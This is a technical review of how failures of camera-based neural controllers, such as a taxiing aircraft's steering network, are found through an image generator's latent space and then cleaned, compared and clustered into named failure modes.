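# Grouping and naming the failures of camera-based controllers found in the latent space of an image generator

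## Camera-based controllers, image generators and what counts as a failure mode

A camera-based controller is a neural network, or a system containing one, that turns camera images into steering, braking or other control commands. Self-driving cars, drones and robot arms use such controllers. One way to look for their weaknesses is to replace the camera with an image generator, a model that makes pictures from a list of numbers. A search can then look for numbers whose pictures make the controller fail. It can find hundreds or thousands of failures without explaining any of them. *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* notes that sampling methods provide example failure trajectories but no high-level description of the failures. Sorting the failures into a few distinct, named kinds is a separate task.

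### The closed loop

An image classifier receives a picture, returns a label and has no influence on the next picture. A controller does have such influence. It steers the vehicle, the vehicle moves, and the next camera image differs because of it. Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, write one turn of the loop as

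xₖ₊₁ = D(xₖ, C(P(xₖ, eₖ)))

Here xₖ is the state of the vehicle at step k, such as its distance from the car in front, and eₖ is the environment, including the weather, the look of the car in front and anything else on the road. The perception system P turns the state and environment into an image, the controller C turns the image into a command, and the dynamics D turn the current state and the command into the next state. Applying the equation repeatedly shows that the vehicle's final position depends on where it started and on the environment at every step from e₀ to eₖ₋₁.

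For simple vehicles, D is textbook mechanics, and C is a network the tester already has. P is harder to specify because nobody can write down every image a camera might produce when a car is five metres ahead. Cai and colleagues therefore use a trained generator to define that set of images, a method a Stanford group had worked out earlier for a taxiing aircraft.

### An aircraft, a runway and four numbers

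*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues at Stanford, 2021) uses a flight simulator in which a Cessna 208B with a camera on its right wing taxis down a runway at 5 metres per second. The aircraft's state consists of the cross-track error p, its distance in metres from the centreline, and the heading error θ, the angle between its nose and the direction of the runway. The controller estimates p and θ from a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle, φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ. In each time step Δt, the cross-track error changes by vΔt sin θ and the heading error by (v/L)Δt tan φ, where v is the speed and L, the distance between the front and back wheels, is 5 metres. The aircraft has left the runway when p passes 10 metres on either side.

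Katz and colleagues trained their generator on 10,000 simulator images. Its inputs are the two state variables, p and θ, and two latent numbers, each drawn at random between −1 and 1. The latent numbers have to account for everything that can change in the picture while p and θ stay the same. On this runway that is mainly the aircraft's position along it, which determines how much of a painted centreline dash is in view. Connecting the generator to the controller gives a single network that maps these four numbers to a steering command, so the 128-pixel image is no longer an input.

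Katz and colleagues aimed to prove safety rather than search for failures. They divided the state space into 16,384 cells, computed the range of steering commands for each cell over all latent values, and calculated where those commands could take the aircraft. An aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error stays on the runway and settles near the centre within 16 seconds. The result for the remaining cells is inconclusive because the calculation overestimates where the aircraft can go, so some of those cells may still be safe. They suggest that the same methods could also find failure trajectories.

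Their generator had defects that would distort such a search. It often produced images with artefacts at the edge of the latent range, so they cut the range to between −0.8 and 0.8. Otherwise, faults of the generator might well have been counted as faults of the controller. Another version of the generator appeared to produce only images from between the dashes, so no search using it could have found a failure that needs a dash in the picture.

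Two papers disagree about what latent numbers represent. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) treats them as natural variation in the environment, such as lighting and viewpoint. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, object that they have no physical meaning, so a proof must allow them a wide range and therefore cover images that no real camera would produce. Their camera model drops the latent numbers and computes the image from the physical state alone. That is sensible for a proof but gives up too much for the study of failures, because the images could not show darkness or rain unless someone had already made it part of the state. The objection still matters, though, because nothing guarantees that two neighbouring latent codes mean similar things.

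### Codes, regions, groups and modes

A latent code is the vector of numbers from which a generator makes one image or scene. In the taxiing system, it is the pair of latent numbers. A failure code is a latent code whose scene makes the controller violate its specification, here "stay on the runway". If the latent code comes with a starting state, the failure code includes both.

The definition includes the starting state because it can settle the outcome. An aircraft that starts half a metre inside the edge and points 25 degrees outward moves towards the edge at 5 × sin 25°, or about 2.1 metres per second, and crosses it in roughly a quarter of a second. Even with perfectly accurate estimates of p and θ, the steering rule turns the nose back by only about 5 degrees in that time, so practically every latent code fails. The proof by Katz and colleagues means that no code in the restricted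 range fails from the centreline with the nose straight ahead. The image can decide the outcome only for starting states between these extremes, so a list of failing codes without their starting states would mix hopeless positions with real errors of perception.

A closed-loop failure is also a trajectory rather than a single image. When the wheels cross the edge, the image may be ordinary and the controller may read it correctly, because the misreading that sent the aircraft there came a second or two earlier. The equation of Cai and colleagues allows a new environment value at every step, so a tester can hold one latent code fixed for a whole run or draw a new one at each step. With new draws, twenty steps of taxiing take forty latent numbers instead of two, and the "failing code" is a series of codes.

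A failure region is a part of latent space in which the measured failure rate exceeds a stated threshold. It may contain codes that pass, and a single failing code surrounded by passing ones is not a region. A failure group is a set of failures that a clustering method puts together, before anyone has shown that they share a cause. A failure mode is a recurring way of failing with a common condition or cause.

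Clustering can split one failure mode across several groups or put several modes in one group. Suppose, as an invented example, that the taxiing controller misjudges its offset whenever no centreline dash is in view, and that this is one mode. If the codes that produce such pictures lie in two distant corners of the latent square, a clustering program would report two groups. It might also group these failures with those of aircraft that started too close to the edge to be saved. A failure taxonomy lists modes with their names, descriptions, members and frequencies, and the groups are only candidates for that list.

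### Kinds of generator

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses an image into a latent code and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that code. Training also keeps the codes close to a simple probability distribution, so that a random sample from that distribution decodes into a plausible image.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. A generator makes images from random codes, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The taxiing generator began as a conditional GAN, which takes a label along with the code. Here the label was the aircraft's state. Katz and colleagues then trained a smaller network to imitate the generator, because their proof tools could not handle the original.

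StyleGAN, a family of GANs from NVIDIA, has three latent spaces instead of one. The random code is in a space called Z. A small network maps it to a second code in a space called W, where visible properties tend to be easier to separate. Each layer of the generator then converts the W code into its own scaling factors, one per channel. Together, these factors form a code in the style space S. Each StyleGAN image therefore has a code in all three spaces, and two images that are close in one space may be far apart in another.

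A diffusion model learns to remove noise that has been added to images in many small steps. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step. Flow matching, a closely related method, learns a velocity field that carries noise to data. Video generators usually run these processes inside the compressed space of a VAE (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*). "Latent code" can therefore mean either the compressed video that the VAE decodes or the noise from which the process began.

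A video world model predicts how a scene will evolve, often in response to actions. Wu and colleagues distinguish models whose sequence of controls is fixed in advance from interactive models, which accept new controls during the run. Closed-loop testing requires an interactive model.

### What driving and robotics use in 2026

GANs have largely given way to larger models. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) includes a table of driving world models in which nearly all of the simulators are diffusion models or transformers. Their latent representations range from single vectors to image-shaped arrays, bird's-eye-view grids and three-dimensional occupancy maps.

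*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a diffusion model that produces camera video in real time for a driving policy, the network that chooses the car's path. The model takes a first frame, a text prompt for weather, lighting and time of day, a drawn map with lane lines and boxes for other road users, and a memory of the frames already generated. After the policy acts, a simulator redraws the map and the model renders the next frames. Waymo (2026) has adapted Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general world model, to produce both camera and lidar data, with time of day and weather set in plain language. *GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a latent diffusion model built by the British company Wayve. Autonomous Vehicle International describes its successor, GAIA-3, as a step from visual synthesis to evaluating driving systems. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports closed-loop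 training and testing of driving policies. In robotics, *ProWorld* (2026) presents a model that returns several camera views and the robot's own joint readings to the policy after each action.

In these systems, much of the variation that the taxiing generator captured in two unlabelled numbers comes from readable inputs, so a tester who finds a failure under the prompt "night, rain" already knows something about it. The rest comes from the noise, which consists of a very large set of numbers. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer et al., 2026) searched the initial noise of two video world models, about a million numbers for driving and 50,000 for robot manipulation. It held the past frames and the vehicle's actions fixed, so that only the noise determined the video. It then adjusted the noise by gradient steps towards an event described in words, such as "a collision occurs", using the yes-or-no answer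 of a vision-language model (VLM), a model that takes images and text and answers in text. A penalty kept the noise statistically ordinary so that the videos stayed plausible. The share of task failures and other high-impact outcomes that the evaluation caught rose from 54% to 94%. However, the test was open-loop, meaning that the actions did not respond to the new video, and the tester had to specify in advance what kind of failure to look for.

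Developers have mostly used rates and rankings to check whether generated tests agree with reality. On 501 scenes of 20 seconds each, OmniDreams ranked four policies in the same order as a simulator reconstructed from real recordings, though the count included only incidents within 4 metres of the recorded path. *ProWorld* reports a correlation of 0.95 between generated and real success rates, over three policies and four tasks. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) surveys many such comparisons and finds that the two rates do not always match but that the results remain useful for ranking. This is encouraging but insufficient for a taxonomy, because two simulators can agree that a policy fails in 5% of runs while it fails for different reasons in each.

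### The task

Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, give the task a formal statement. Let F be a set of recorded failures, each a sequence of observations that runs from before the failure to after it. The task is to find a mapping

H: F → {(sₗ, dₗ, κₗ, Fₗ, fₗ)}, l = 1, …, L

in which every failure mode l has a name sₗ, a short description dₗ, keywords κₗ, a set of members Fₗ taken from F, and a frequency fₗ = |Fₗ| / |F|. Nobody supplies the modes in advance, and the number L is part of the answer. One of their illustrations is a mode named "Rear-End Collisions: Insufficient Following Distance", whose members all show a vehicle that fails to keep a safe gap.

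When the failures come from a latent search, each element of F is a failure code with its starting state and the trajectory that followed. A mode's frequency is then its share of the failures found, which does not measure how often the mode would occur on a road. A search that keeps returning to the area around the first failures it found will inflate one mode's share at the expense of the others.

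Testers can build such a list in two main ways. The first is to group the codes with a clustering program, then have a person or a VLM look at the images from each group and name it. This keeps the link to the generator, so a tester can draw new codes from a group and see whether they fail too, but it relies on nearby codes failing for similar reasons. The second, which Gupta and colleagues use, is to have a VLM describe each failure and propose a cause, then have a language model sort the descriptions into categories. These categories are readable from the outset and refer to causes, but the VLM's omissions and fabrications carry over into the taxonomy.

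Much of the published evidence for both routes concerns image classifiers, which involve no control loop. Gupta and colleagues worked with robot manipulation in kitchens, dashcam videos of car crashes and simulated indoor navigation, and none of those failures came from a generator's latent space. Katz and colleagues and Cai and colleagues closed the loop through a generator, but they aimed to prove safety and had no collection of failures to sort. Very little published work covers every step from a closed-loop latent search to a checked list of named modes, and for most steps the best available results come from related systems.

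## Preparing failure codes and choosing the space to compare them in

A latent search produces a log of codes and outcomes. Some of the logged failures started in positions from which no controller could have recovered, some come from images that no real camera would produce, and many repeat one another. A clustering program gives all of them equal weight, so the tester has to sort through the log before grouping the failures.

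### Separating errors of vision from hopeless starts

In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) also studied the taxiing Cessna, but with images taken directly from the flight simulator instead of a generator. A vision error matters only through what it makes the vehicle do next. The same misjudgement can wreck a fast drone beside a wall but do no harm in an empty hallway. Chakraborty and Bansal therefore looked for the complete set of starting states from which the controller steers the aircraft off the runway. Control engineers call this set the backward reachable tube.

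Besides offset and heading, the state here includes the position along the runway. Chakraborty and Bansal took 101 values of each of the three, which gives about a million grid points. At every point the simulator rendered the camera image and the controller turned it into a steering command. The result is a table of commands, and the rest of the calculation needs no images. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the edge of the runway, negative once the aircraft is off it. The method computes

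V(x, t) = min l(ζ(τ)), over all times τ from t to T

where ζ(τ) is the state at time τ of an aircraft that starts at x and follows the controller. V is thus the smallest clearance the aircraft will have before the final time T, and the tube consists of the states where V is zero or less. At time T, V equals l. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backwards from there and computes each earlier value from later ones, so nobody has to simulate a whole run from every grid point. The taxiing analysis took about 6.5 hours. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that separate simulations would have taken 67.5 days.

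They then repeated the calculation for an ideal system that always knows its true state. An aircraft inside the ideal tube will leave the runway whatever the camera shows, so vision caused only the failures from states in the real tube but outside the ideal one. Most of these states were near the two edges of the runway.

This comparison suits a latent search because the ideal tube does not depend on the images. The tester can calculate it once, use it for every latent code, and set aside starting states from which the controller would fail even if it knew the true state. The real tube takes much more computation because it applies to only one environment, such as one airport at one time of day, so each new latent code would need another million images. The grid also grows quickly with the number of state variables. For a wheeled indoor robot with five, it had about 24 million points and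 the analysis took 6.5 days. A driving network that goes straight from pixels to steering has no state estimate to replace with the true one, so the tester would need a reference controller that reads the true state.

### How the causes came to light

Chakraborty and Bansal used the tubes to decide where to look, then worked out the visual causes by hand. From one group of starting states 110 metres along the runway, the network mistook a painted side strip for the centreline and steered towards it. When they covered the strip with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied safely. It also taxied safely from the same state at nine in the evening, because the strip was too dark to see. When they blended the daytime strip into the night image, the error in the estimated offset grew with the strip's brightness.

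Near the left edge at 190 metres, night had the opposite effect. The network could no longer detect the centreline, and the aircraft left the runway from a state that was safe in the morning. Because darkness removes one failure and causes another, "night" is a poor name for a failure mode of this controller. The tube was also larger to the right of the centreline, where the camera on the right wing sees less of the runway. Indoors, the robot drove into one wall, but its network predicted a sensible path when that wall was given the colour of another.

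The edits to the strip and the wall make these explanations convincing because each changes one thing and the outcome changes with it, but they required human judgement at every step. Chakraborty and Bansal name generative models and clustering as possible ways to automate the analysis.

### Choosing the moment and keeping the record

The tester can also use the ideal tube to choose which part of a failing run to represent. Once the aircraft enters the tube, even perfect vision would not save it, so the harmful images all come earlier. The tester can keep the frames from the moment the controller's command first differed clearly from the one the true state would have produced until the aircraft entered the tube. If the search draws a new latent code at every step, this window isolates the few codes that caused the failure. The rule works less well for slow drift, where small errors add up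 over the whole run and the window covers most of it.

Each failure code should be stored with this window, its starting state, the kind of violation and the search method that found it. The failure counts are hard to interpret without the search method, because random search needed 145 simulations on average to find the painted-strip failure once, while a local search around one such failure could return hundreds.

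### Scenes that the generator got wrong

A generator can draw scenes badly, and the bad scenes can form a compact group. Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, searched the latent spaces of several text-to-image diffusion models and of StyleGAN-XL for codes that produce wrong images. With the prompt "A photo of a cat", some codes produced distorted pictures that made no sense to people. These codes had an ordinary mean and spread, and they passed a Shapiro-Wilk test, which checks whether a set of numbers could plausibly come from a normal distribution.

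Liu and colleagues then grew a region around each such code by gradually widening the limits of every dimension, and stopped when the codes became outliers or the distortion disappeared. Samples from a region all gave similar distorted images, even with other prompts. If these codes made a controller fail, clustering would place them in a compact group, and new codes from the same region would make it fail too. The group would pass most consistency checks, and someone would have to look at the images to see that the generator was at fault.

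A second network may fail to notice that a picture is unintelligible. When Liu and colleagues steered the search towards a chosen class, both a standard classifier and a specially hardened one assigned that class to unintelligible pictures with high confidence. The classifiers used as judges also reported failures where there were none. Human checkers confirmed 80.7% of the latent-space failures in Stable Diffusion 2.1, and the rest were classifier errors.

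Defective images can be rare among ordinary samples and still make up most of the failures. In *DILLEMA* (2025), people checked 300 randomly chosen test images from a diffusion model and found one that no longer matched its original label. Suppose a driving generator produces defective scenes at the same rate, every defective scene makes the controller fail, and one in a thousand sound scenes does too. About three-quarters of the failures would then come from defective scenes, and a search that moves towards failures could raise that share. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, 2021) showed a related problem in software testing, where invalid images make a test suite look more thorough than it is.

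Automatic filters often use a VAE trained on the same images as the system under test. The VAE rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that an image is unlike the training data. SelfOracle, a detector of this type for driving systems, fits a gamma distribution to the errors on the training images and sets the threshold so that, for example, 1% of good images would exceed it. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) compared two such filters with 220 human assessors on images from five test generators for classifiers. The filters accepted 84% of the images and matched human judgement 78% of the time. They had trouble with visually rich datasets and with images that differed from the training data but that people still found valid.

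That last weakness is serious here because a controller is most likely to fail on scenes unlike its training data. A strict threshold would delete the rarest failure modes together with the artefacts, so it is safer to set the flagged scenes aside for a person to inspect.

Generated video has further defects. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) lists incoherence between successive frames as a known fault of diffusion models that make driving scenes. In *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025), a VLM checks every generated clip for vanishing objects, warped shapes, rendering glitches and jumps in time, and the pipeline discards the clips that the VLM flags.

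When testing a controller, the image must also match the state given to the generator, which a filter that looks only for visual defects cannot check. If the generator receives an offset of two metres but draws the centreline where it would appear at one metre, the image looks flawless, but the controller steers for the wrong offset. Riccio and Tonella found a related problem in classification, where images that counted as valid did not always keep their intended label. A tester can look for such mismatches with a separately trained state estimator or by rendering the same state in a conventional simulator.

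### Why raw latent distance says so little

Removing duplicates and forming groups both require a distance between failures. The straight-line distance between latent codes is of limited use because in high dimensions nearly all pairs of codes are about equally far apart.

Two independent codes of n = 512 numbers, with each number drawn from a standard normal distribution, are typically about 32 apart. The difference in each coordinate has variance 2, so the squared distance has mean 2n = 1,024 and standard deviation 2√(2n) = 64. Near a distance of 32, a change of 64 in the square corresponds to a change of about 64 / (2 × 32) = 1 in the distance. The distance therefore has a standard deviation of about 1, and about 95% of pairs are between 30 and 34 apart. The standard deviation stays near 1 however many dimensions there are. For the roughly one million noise numbers of the driving world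 model in *StressDream*, the typical distance would be about 1,414, again with a standard deviation of about 1.

Latent codes are nearly all the same distance apart, which makes failures hard to group. Suppose a controller fails in glare, which occurs when the first latent number is above 2, and in darkness, which occurs when it is below −2, and the other 511 numbers have no effect. Two glare failures are then about 32.0 apart on average, and a glare failure and a darkness failure about 32.3. This gap is a third of the usual spread in distances, so it is hard to detect by comparing pairs. Pooling many codes helps, because the variance of the failures along the first number is nearly six times that along any other. Codes that a local search found from the same starting point are the main exception. They are close together, so clusters in raw latent space tend to reflect where the search started.

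### Measuring distance by image change

Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, define the distance between two codes as the distance between their images. For small steps this leads to a simple formula. Let G be the generator and J its Jacobian, the matrix that holds the rate at which each pixel changes with each latent number. A small step δ changes the image by about Jδ, so

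‖G(z + δ) − G(z)‖² ≈ δᵀJᵀJδ

The matrix JᵀJ has one row and one column per latent number, whatever the size of the image. Its eigenvectors are directions in latent space, and each eigenvalue measures how fast the image changes along its direction. In the GANs that Wang and Ponce examined, the eigenvalues spanned 5 to 10 orders of magnitude. Moving along a few directions changed large features such as the pose or size of an animal, while moving along most changed only shading or background detail. In a study with 185 people, 93.5% reported a change along the strongest directions and 48.5% along the weakest, although the steps along the strongest were 5 to 10 times shorter. A random step mixes all the directions, which hides these differences. Wang and Ponce call this effect an illusion of isotropy.

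Computing the full matrix for one code takes roughly one backward pass through the network per latent dimension, so 2,000 failure codes in 512 dimensions take about a million passes. Wang and Ponce offer two ways to reduce this computation. An iterative method finds the strongest directions without building the whole matrix, and one average matrix can be used for the entire space if the geometry is similar everywhere. They measured this similarity by correlating the matrices at different codes. The correlation was 0.87 to 0.89 in StyleGAN's W space but only 0.64 to 0.73 in Z, so the average is more trustworthy in W.

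The formula does not hold for codes that are far apart. Rendering both images and measuring the difference directly is simpler for those, and requires one image per code. The matrix is more useful for small moves, such as sampling new scenes around a known failure.

In both cases the answer depends on how one compares images. A latent distance built on pixel differences has all the flaws of pixel differences, as *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) points out, and one built on a standard classifier's features can be fooled in the same ways as the classifier. *JLD* (2026) describes the usual perceptual alternatives. LPIPS, which Wang and Ponce used, weights network features according to human judgements of similarity. DISTS fits weights to statistics of the features, and DreamSim retrains the network on human comparisons of image triplets.

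A perceptual distance of this kind can remove near-duplicates. The tester keeps one failure, drops later ones whose images are within a threshold of it and whose starting state and violation also match, and records how many failures the kept one represents. A distance over the whole image can wrongly match failures when the cause is a small detail. The painted strip on the runway fills little of the picture, so frames with and without it might count as duplicates. Requiring the controller's outputs to match as well reduces that risk.

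### StyleGAN's three latent spaces

A tester with a StyleGAN can also compare codes in W or S instead of Z. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) measured how cleanly these spaces separate visible properties. They sampled 500,000 codes from a generator of portraits and ran 40 classifiers on the images, for attributes such as grey hair or a smile. They kept the 31 attributes with enough examples and trained regressors to predict them from the codes. The disentanglement score, which has a maximum of 1 and is high if each latent dimension captures at most one attribute, was 0.31 for Z, 0.54 for W and 0.75 for S. The completeness score, which is high if each attribute depends on at most one dimension, was 0.21 for Z, 0.57 for W and 0.87 for S.

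These scores describe single dimensions, not distances between codes. In the model for images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, W has 512 dimensions and S has 9,088, so a distance over all of S adds up thousands of differences that may be unrelated to the failure. *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers* (Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed, 2022) found that, on handwritten digits, S separated errors from correct answers better than Z did, but distances worked better over about 100 selected dimensions than over all of them. The scores also come from images of faces and cover only attributes that the classifiers could recognise. A generator of road scenes may do worse, since darkness, headlights and wet reflections often appear together in its training images.

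Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, chose S for testing image classifiers and detectors, citing the scores of 0.75 and 0.54. They concede that the separation is imperfect and limit the size of each change to avoid artefacts. The scores are a suitable basis for their choice because their method changes one channel at a time and does not need distances between codes.

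### Embeddings from other networks

A tester can also compare failures using the controller's own features, by recording the activity of an inner layer for each frame in the window and comparing those vectors. Small details that affect the controller, such as the painted strip, then count for more than they would in a general image distance. However, a layer close to the output could place failures with different causes side by side. For example, a bright strip by day and an invisible centreline at night may both lead to the same wrong offset. An earlier layer is less likely to group them together.

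CLIP, a model from OpenAI trained to match images with captions, gives an embedding that does not depend on the controller. It places images and words in one space, which helps with naming later, but it is less suited to geometry. Liu and colleagues attribute several errors of text-to-image models to CLIP, which captures objects well but the relations between them poorly, and the relation between car and lane often matters most for a controller. Images close together in CLIP space can also share few of the tags a person would give them.

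A third option is to train an embedding on the controller's successes and failures. Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *RoboMD*, did this for robot arms that lift, stack and place objects while the colours, sizes and lighting change. Their network combines the camera image with a short text, such as "Change the can color to red", and produces a vector of 512 numbers. Part of its training loss is

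L = Σ [ dᵢⱼ if i and j had the same outcome; max(0, m − dᵢⱼ) if they did not ]

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the vectors of runs i and j, and m is a fixed margin. The first term pulls runs with the same outcome together, and the second pushes a success and a failure apart until they are at least m from each other.

The groups in this embedding look very well separated. Their silhouette scores, which compare how close each point is to its own group and to the nearest other group, ranged from 0.84 to 0.95 over five combinations of task and policy, where 1 is the best value. Much of that follows from the loss, which rewards separating successes from failures. Sagar and colleagues do not say whether they computed the scores on runs left out of training. Their lighting test also suggests that the embedding separates outcomes. As a red light dimmed over five demonstrations, the largest step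 in the embedding, 0.35, came where the outcome changed from failure to success. On 21 variations new to the system, it predicted failure with 61% to 80% accuracy, which is useful but far below what the silhouette scores might suggest.

For a taxonomy, the first term of the loss is a bigger problem than the inflated scores. It ignores why a run failed, so it pulls a failure under green light towards a failure with a red table. At the loss's minimum, all failures would sit at a single point, leaving no modes to find. Training did not go that far, and Sagar and colleagues report that the different variations stayed clearly distinguishable. That result depended heavily on the text descriptions. Compared with an ideal pattern in which each variation resembles only itself, the measured similarities had an error of 0.18 with images and text but 0.62 with images alone. A latent code from a search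 has no text description, so a tester would have to use the images-only version. Before relying on it, the tester should check whether failures with different known causes lie apart, using only failures from runs that were not used in training.

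## Grouping failure codes into distinct modes

Once the tester has cleaned the log and chosen a distance measure, a clustering program can sort the failures into groups. Clustering programs differ in the shapes of group they can find, how they set the number of groups, and how they treat a failure that resembles no other. The last difference matters for safety because a rare failure mode may have left only two or three codes in the log.

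### Four clustering methods

**k-means** needs the number of groups, K, in advance. It places K centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It works well for compact, roundish groups of similar size, but it cuts a long or curved group into pieces. An isolated failure always joins the group with the nearest centre and pulls that centre towards itself. To choose K, testers usually try many values and plot the sum of squared distances between points and their centres. The sum falls as K grows, and they pick the value where the fall levels off. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2024) automated this rule for K between 5 and 35 in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*.

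**A Gaussian mixture** treats the failures as random draws from several bell-shaped clouds, each with its own mean, spread and weight. With a Dirichlet-process prior, the tester does not have to fix the number of clouds. The usual construction breaks a stick of length 1. The first cloud gets a fraction v₁ of the stick, the second a fraction v₂ of what remains, and so on:

πₖ = vₖ(1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₖ₋₁), with each vⱼ drawn from Beta(1, α)

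A small α puts most of the mixture's weight on the first few clouds. The program fits a fixed maximum number of clouds and drops those whose weight falls below a cut-off, so the number of groups depends on α and the cut-off as well as the data. An isolated failure either widens a nearby cloud or gets its own cloud, with so little weight that the program drops it. The main advantage of a mixture is that a tester can draw new codes from any fitted cloud.

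**HDBSCAN** looks for dense groups of any shape and leaves isolated failures ungrouped. It extends DBSCAN, which counts two points as neighbours if they lie within a distance ε of each other. A point with enough neighbours is a core point. Neighbouring core points belong to the same group, along with their other neighbours, and all remaining points are noise. A single ε works badly when some groups are much denser than others, so HDBSCAN considers all values of ε, records how groups merge as ε grows, and keeps the groups that persist over the longest range. The tester has to set the minimum group size but not the number of groups.

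**Graph community detection** links each failure to its k most similar ones and looks for sets with many links inside and few to the outside. The Leiden algorithm searches for the division with the highest modularity,

Q = (1/2m) Σ [Aᵢⱼ − sᵢsⱼ/2m], over all pairs i, j in the same community

where Aᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between i and j, sᵢ is the total weight of i's links, and m is the total weight of all links. The subtracted term is the weight that random linking would give on average. The method needs only a distance between pairs, so it also works for sequences of events. The number of groups follows from the maximum of Q and from the choice of k, and in a large graph the maximum tends to merge small communities. An isolated failure has k links like any other, however distant its neighbours are, so it always ends up in a community.

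### Defuse: regions with one label each

In *Defuse*, Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi (2021) introduced the procedure that later work on latent failure groups has largely followed. They tested classifiers of handwritten digits, house numbers and German traffic signs. For each dataset they trained a VAE, with 10 latent dimensions for digits and house numbers and 15 for signs. They encoded every training image, added a little random noise to the code, decoded it, and kept the new image if the classifier's prediction for it differed from the original image's true label. The method assumes that the noise is too small to change which digit or sign the image shows.

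They then defined what they were looking for. Let q(x) be the latent code of image x, f(x) the classifier's answer and o(x) the correct one. A relaxed misclassification region around a point z′ is the set

A = {x : ‖q(x) − z′‖ < ε}, provided that |{x in A : o(x) ≠ f(x)}| / |A| > ρ

It is a ball in latent space where the share of images that fool the classifier exceeds ρ. The strict version requires every image in the ball to fool it, which Slack and colleagues considered too much to expect. The definition calculates the share over all images in the ball, including those classified correctly, but the clustering step uses only the failures.

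To group the failure codes, they fitted a Dirichlet-process mixture to at most 50,000 of them, allowed up to 100 clusters, and dropped any cluster with a weight of 0.01 or less. With 50,000 codes, a failure mode with fewer than about 500 would therefore be lost unless a larger cluster absorbed it.

Slack and colleagues next drew ten new images from each cloud and had five paid workers label each image. If more than half of the ten majority labels differed from the classifier's output, the cloud counted as a misclassification region. All further images from it then received the same label, which replaced hundreds of separate judgements. Traffic signs require more specialised knowledge, so they judged those clouds themselves. They found 19 misclassification regions for digits, 6 for house numbers and 8 for signs. One region held thin sixes that were classified as ones, and another held 50 km/h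 signs that were classified as 80.

Some of these images were hard for people too. On digits, about 79% of the workers agreed with the majority label for images from the regions, compared with 87% for other images. On house numbers, the figures were 67% and 83%. Some apparent classifier errors may therefore be due to ambiguous images.

To correct the errors, Slack and colleagues trained the classifiers further on the original data and on 256 labelled images from each region. They measured accuracy on another 256 images per region and compared it with the accuracy from training on the individual failures without grouping them.

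| Dataset | Accuracy in regions before | After training on ungrouped failures | After training on regions | Ordinary test accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 29.1% | 58.3% | 96.4% | 98.3%, 99.1% |
| House numbers | 31.2% | 65.4% | 99.9% | 93.2%, 92.8% |
| Traffic signs | 27.8% | not tested | 85.6% | 98.7%, 97.7% |

Slack and colleagues conclude that grouping was critical to the correction, but the comparison favours their method because the new training images and the test images came from the same clouds. For house numbers and signs, they multiplied the spread of each cloud by 0.01 before sampling so that all images from a group would show the same digit or sign. This made the test images nearly copies of the training images. The experiment on digits is a fairer test because it used a factor of 0.5. Because the sampling was narrow, the single human label describes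 the core of a cloud, and codes further out may belong to another class or cause no error.

### A planted fault among traffic signs

A tester who groups real failures rarely knows which groups are correct. *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search* (Speth, Jasper et al., 2025) put a known fault into a traffic-sign classifier and checked whether clustering would recover it.

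Their generator is a conditional autoencoder that takes the class of sign as input, whereas the taxiing generator took the aircraft's state. The tester chooses the class, so they know the correct answer for each image in advance. The latent code has 16 numbers, which represent properties such as brightness, blur and size.

The search starts from a random code with every number between −1 and 1. It takes 20 steps, and each step moves every number by 0.05 in the direction that increases the classifier's error. No number may change by more than 0.5 in total. Generating 86,000 test images for 43 kinds of sign took about seven minutes. Random codes alone made the classifier fail in 7.8% of cases, and the search raised this to 75.9%. For a better classifier, the search raised the failure rate from 1.7% to 44.2%.

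Speth and colleagues then ran HDBSCAN on the codes of images for which the classifier gave the correct sign a low probability. They used the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two codes' 16 numbers. Distances are more informative in such short codes. For 16 normally distributed numbers, the standard deviation of the straight-line distance is about 18% of its typical value, compared with 3% for 512.

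To plant the fault, Speth and colleagues mislabelled training images with bright borders. Brighter borders made a wrong label more likely. In the version they used for clustering, about 10% of the training images passed the brightness threshold. A classifier trained on these labels reached 80.8% test accuracy instead of 89.1%. To locate the fault in latent space, they drew random codes, kept those that decoded into images with a bright border, and used their average as a reference. They measured the distance from this reference to a group's centre as the largest difference in any of the code's 16 numbers.

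For the "No Passing" sign, the original classifier's failures formed three groups, all more than 1.09 from the reference. The faulty classifier had a group of 385 failures only 0.41 from the reference, and the group's centre decoded into a sign with bright surroundings. HDBSCAN left some other failures ungrouped.

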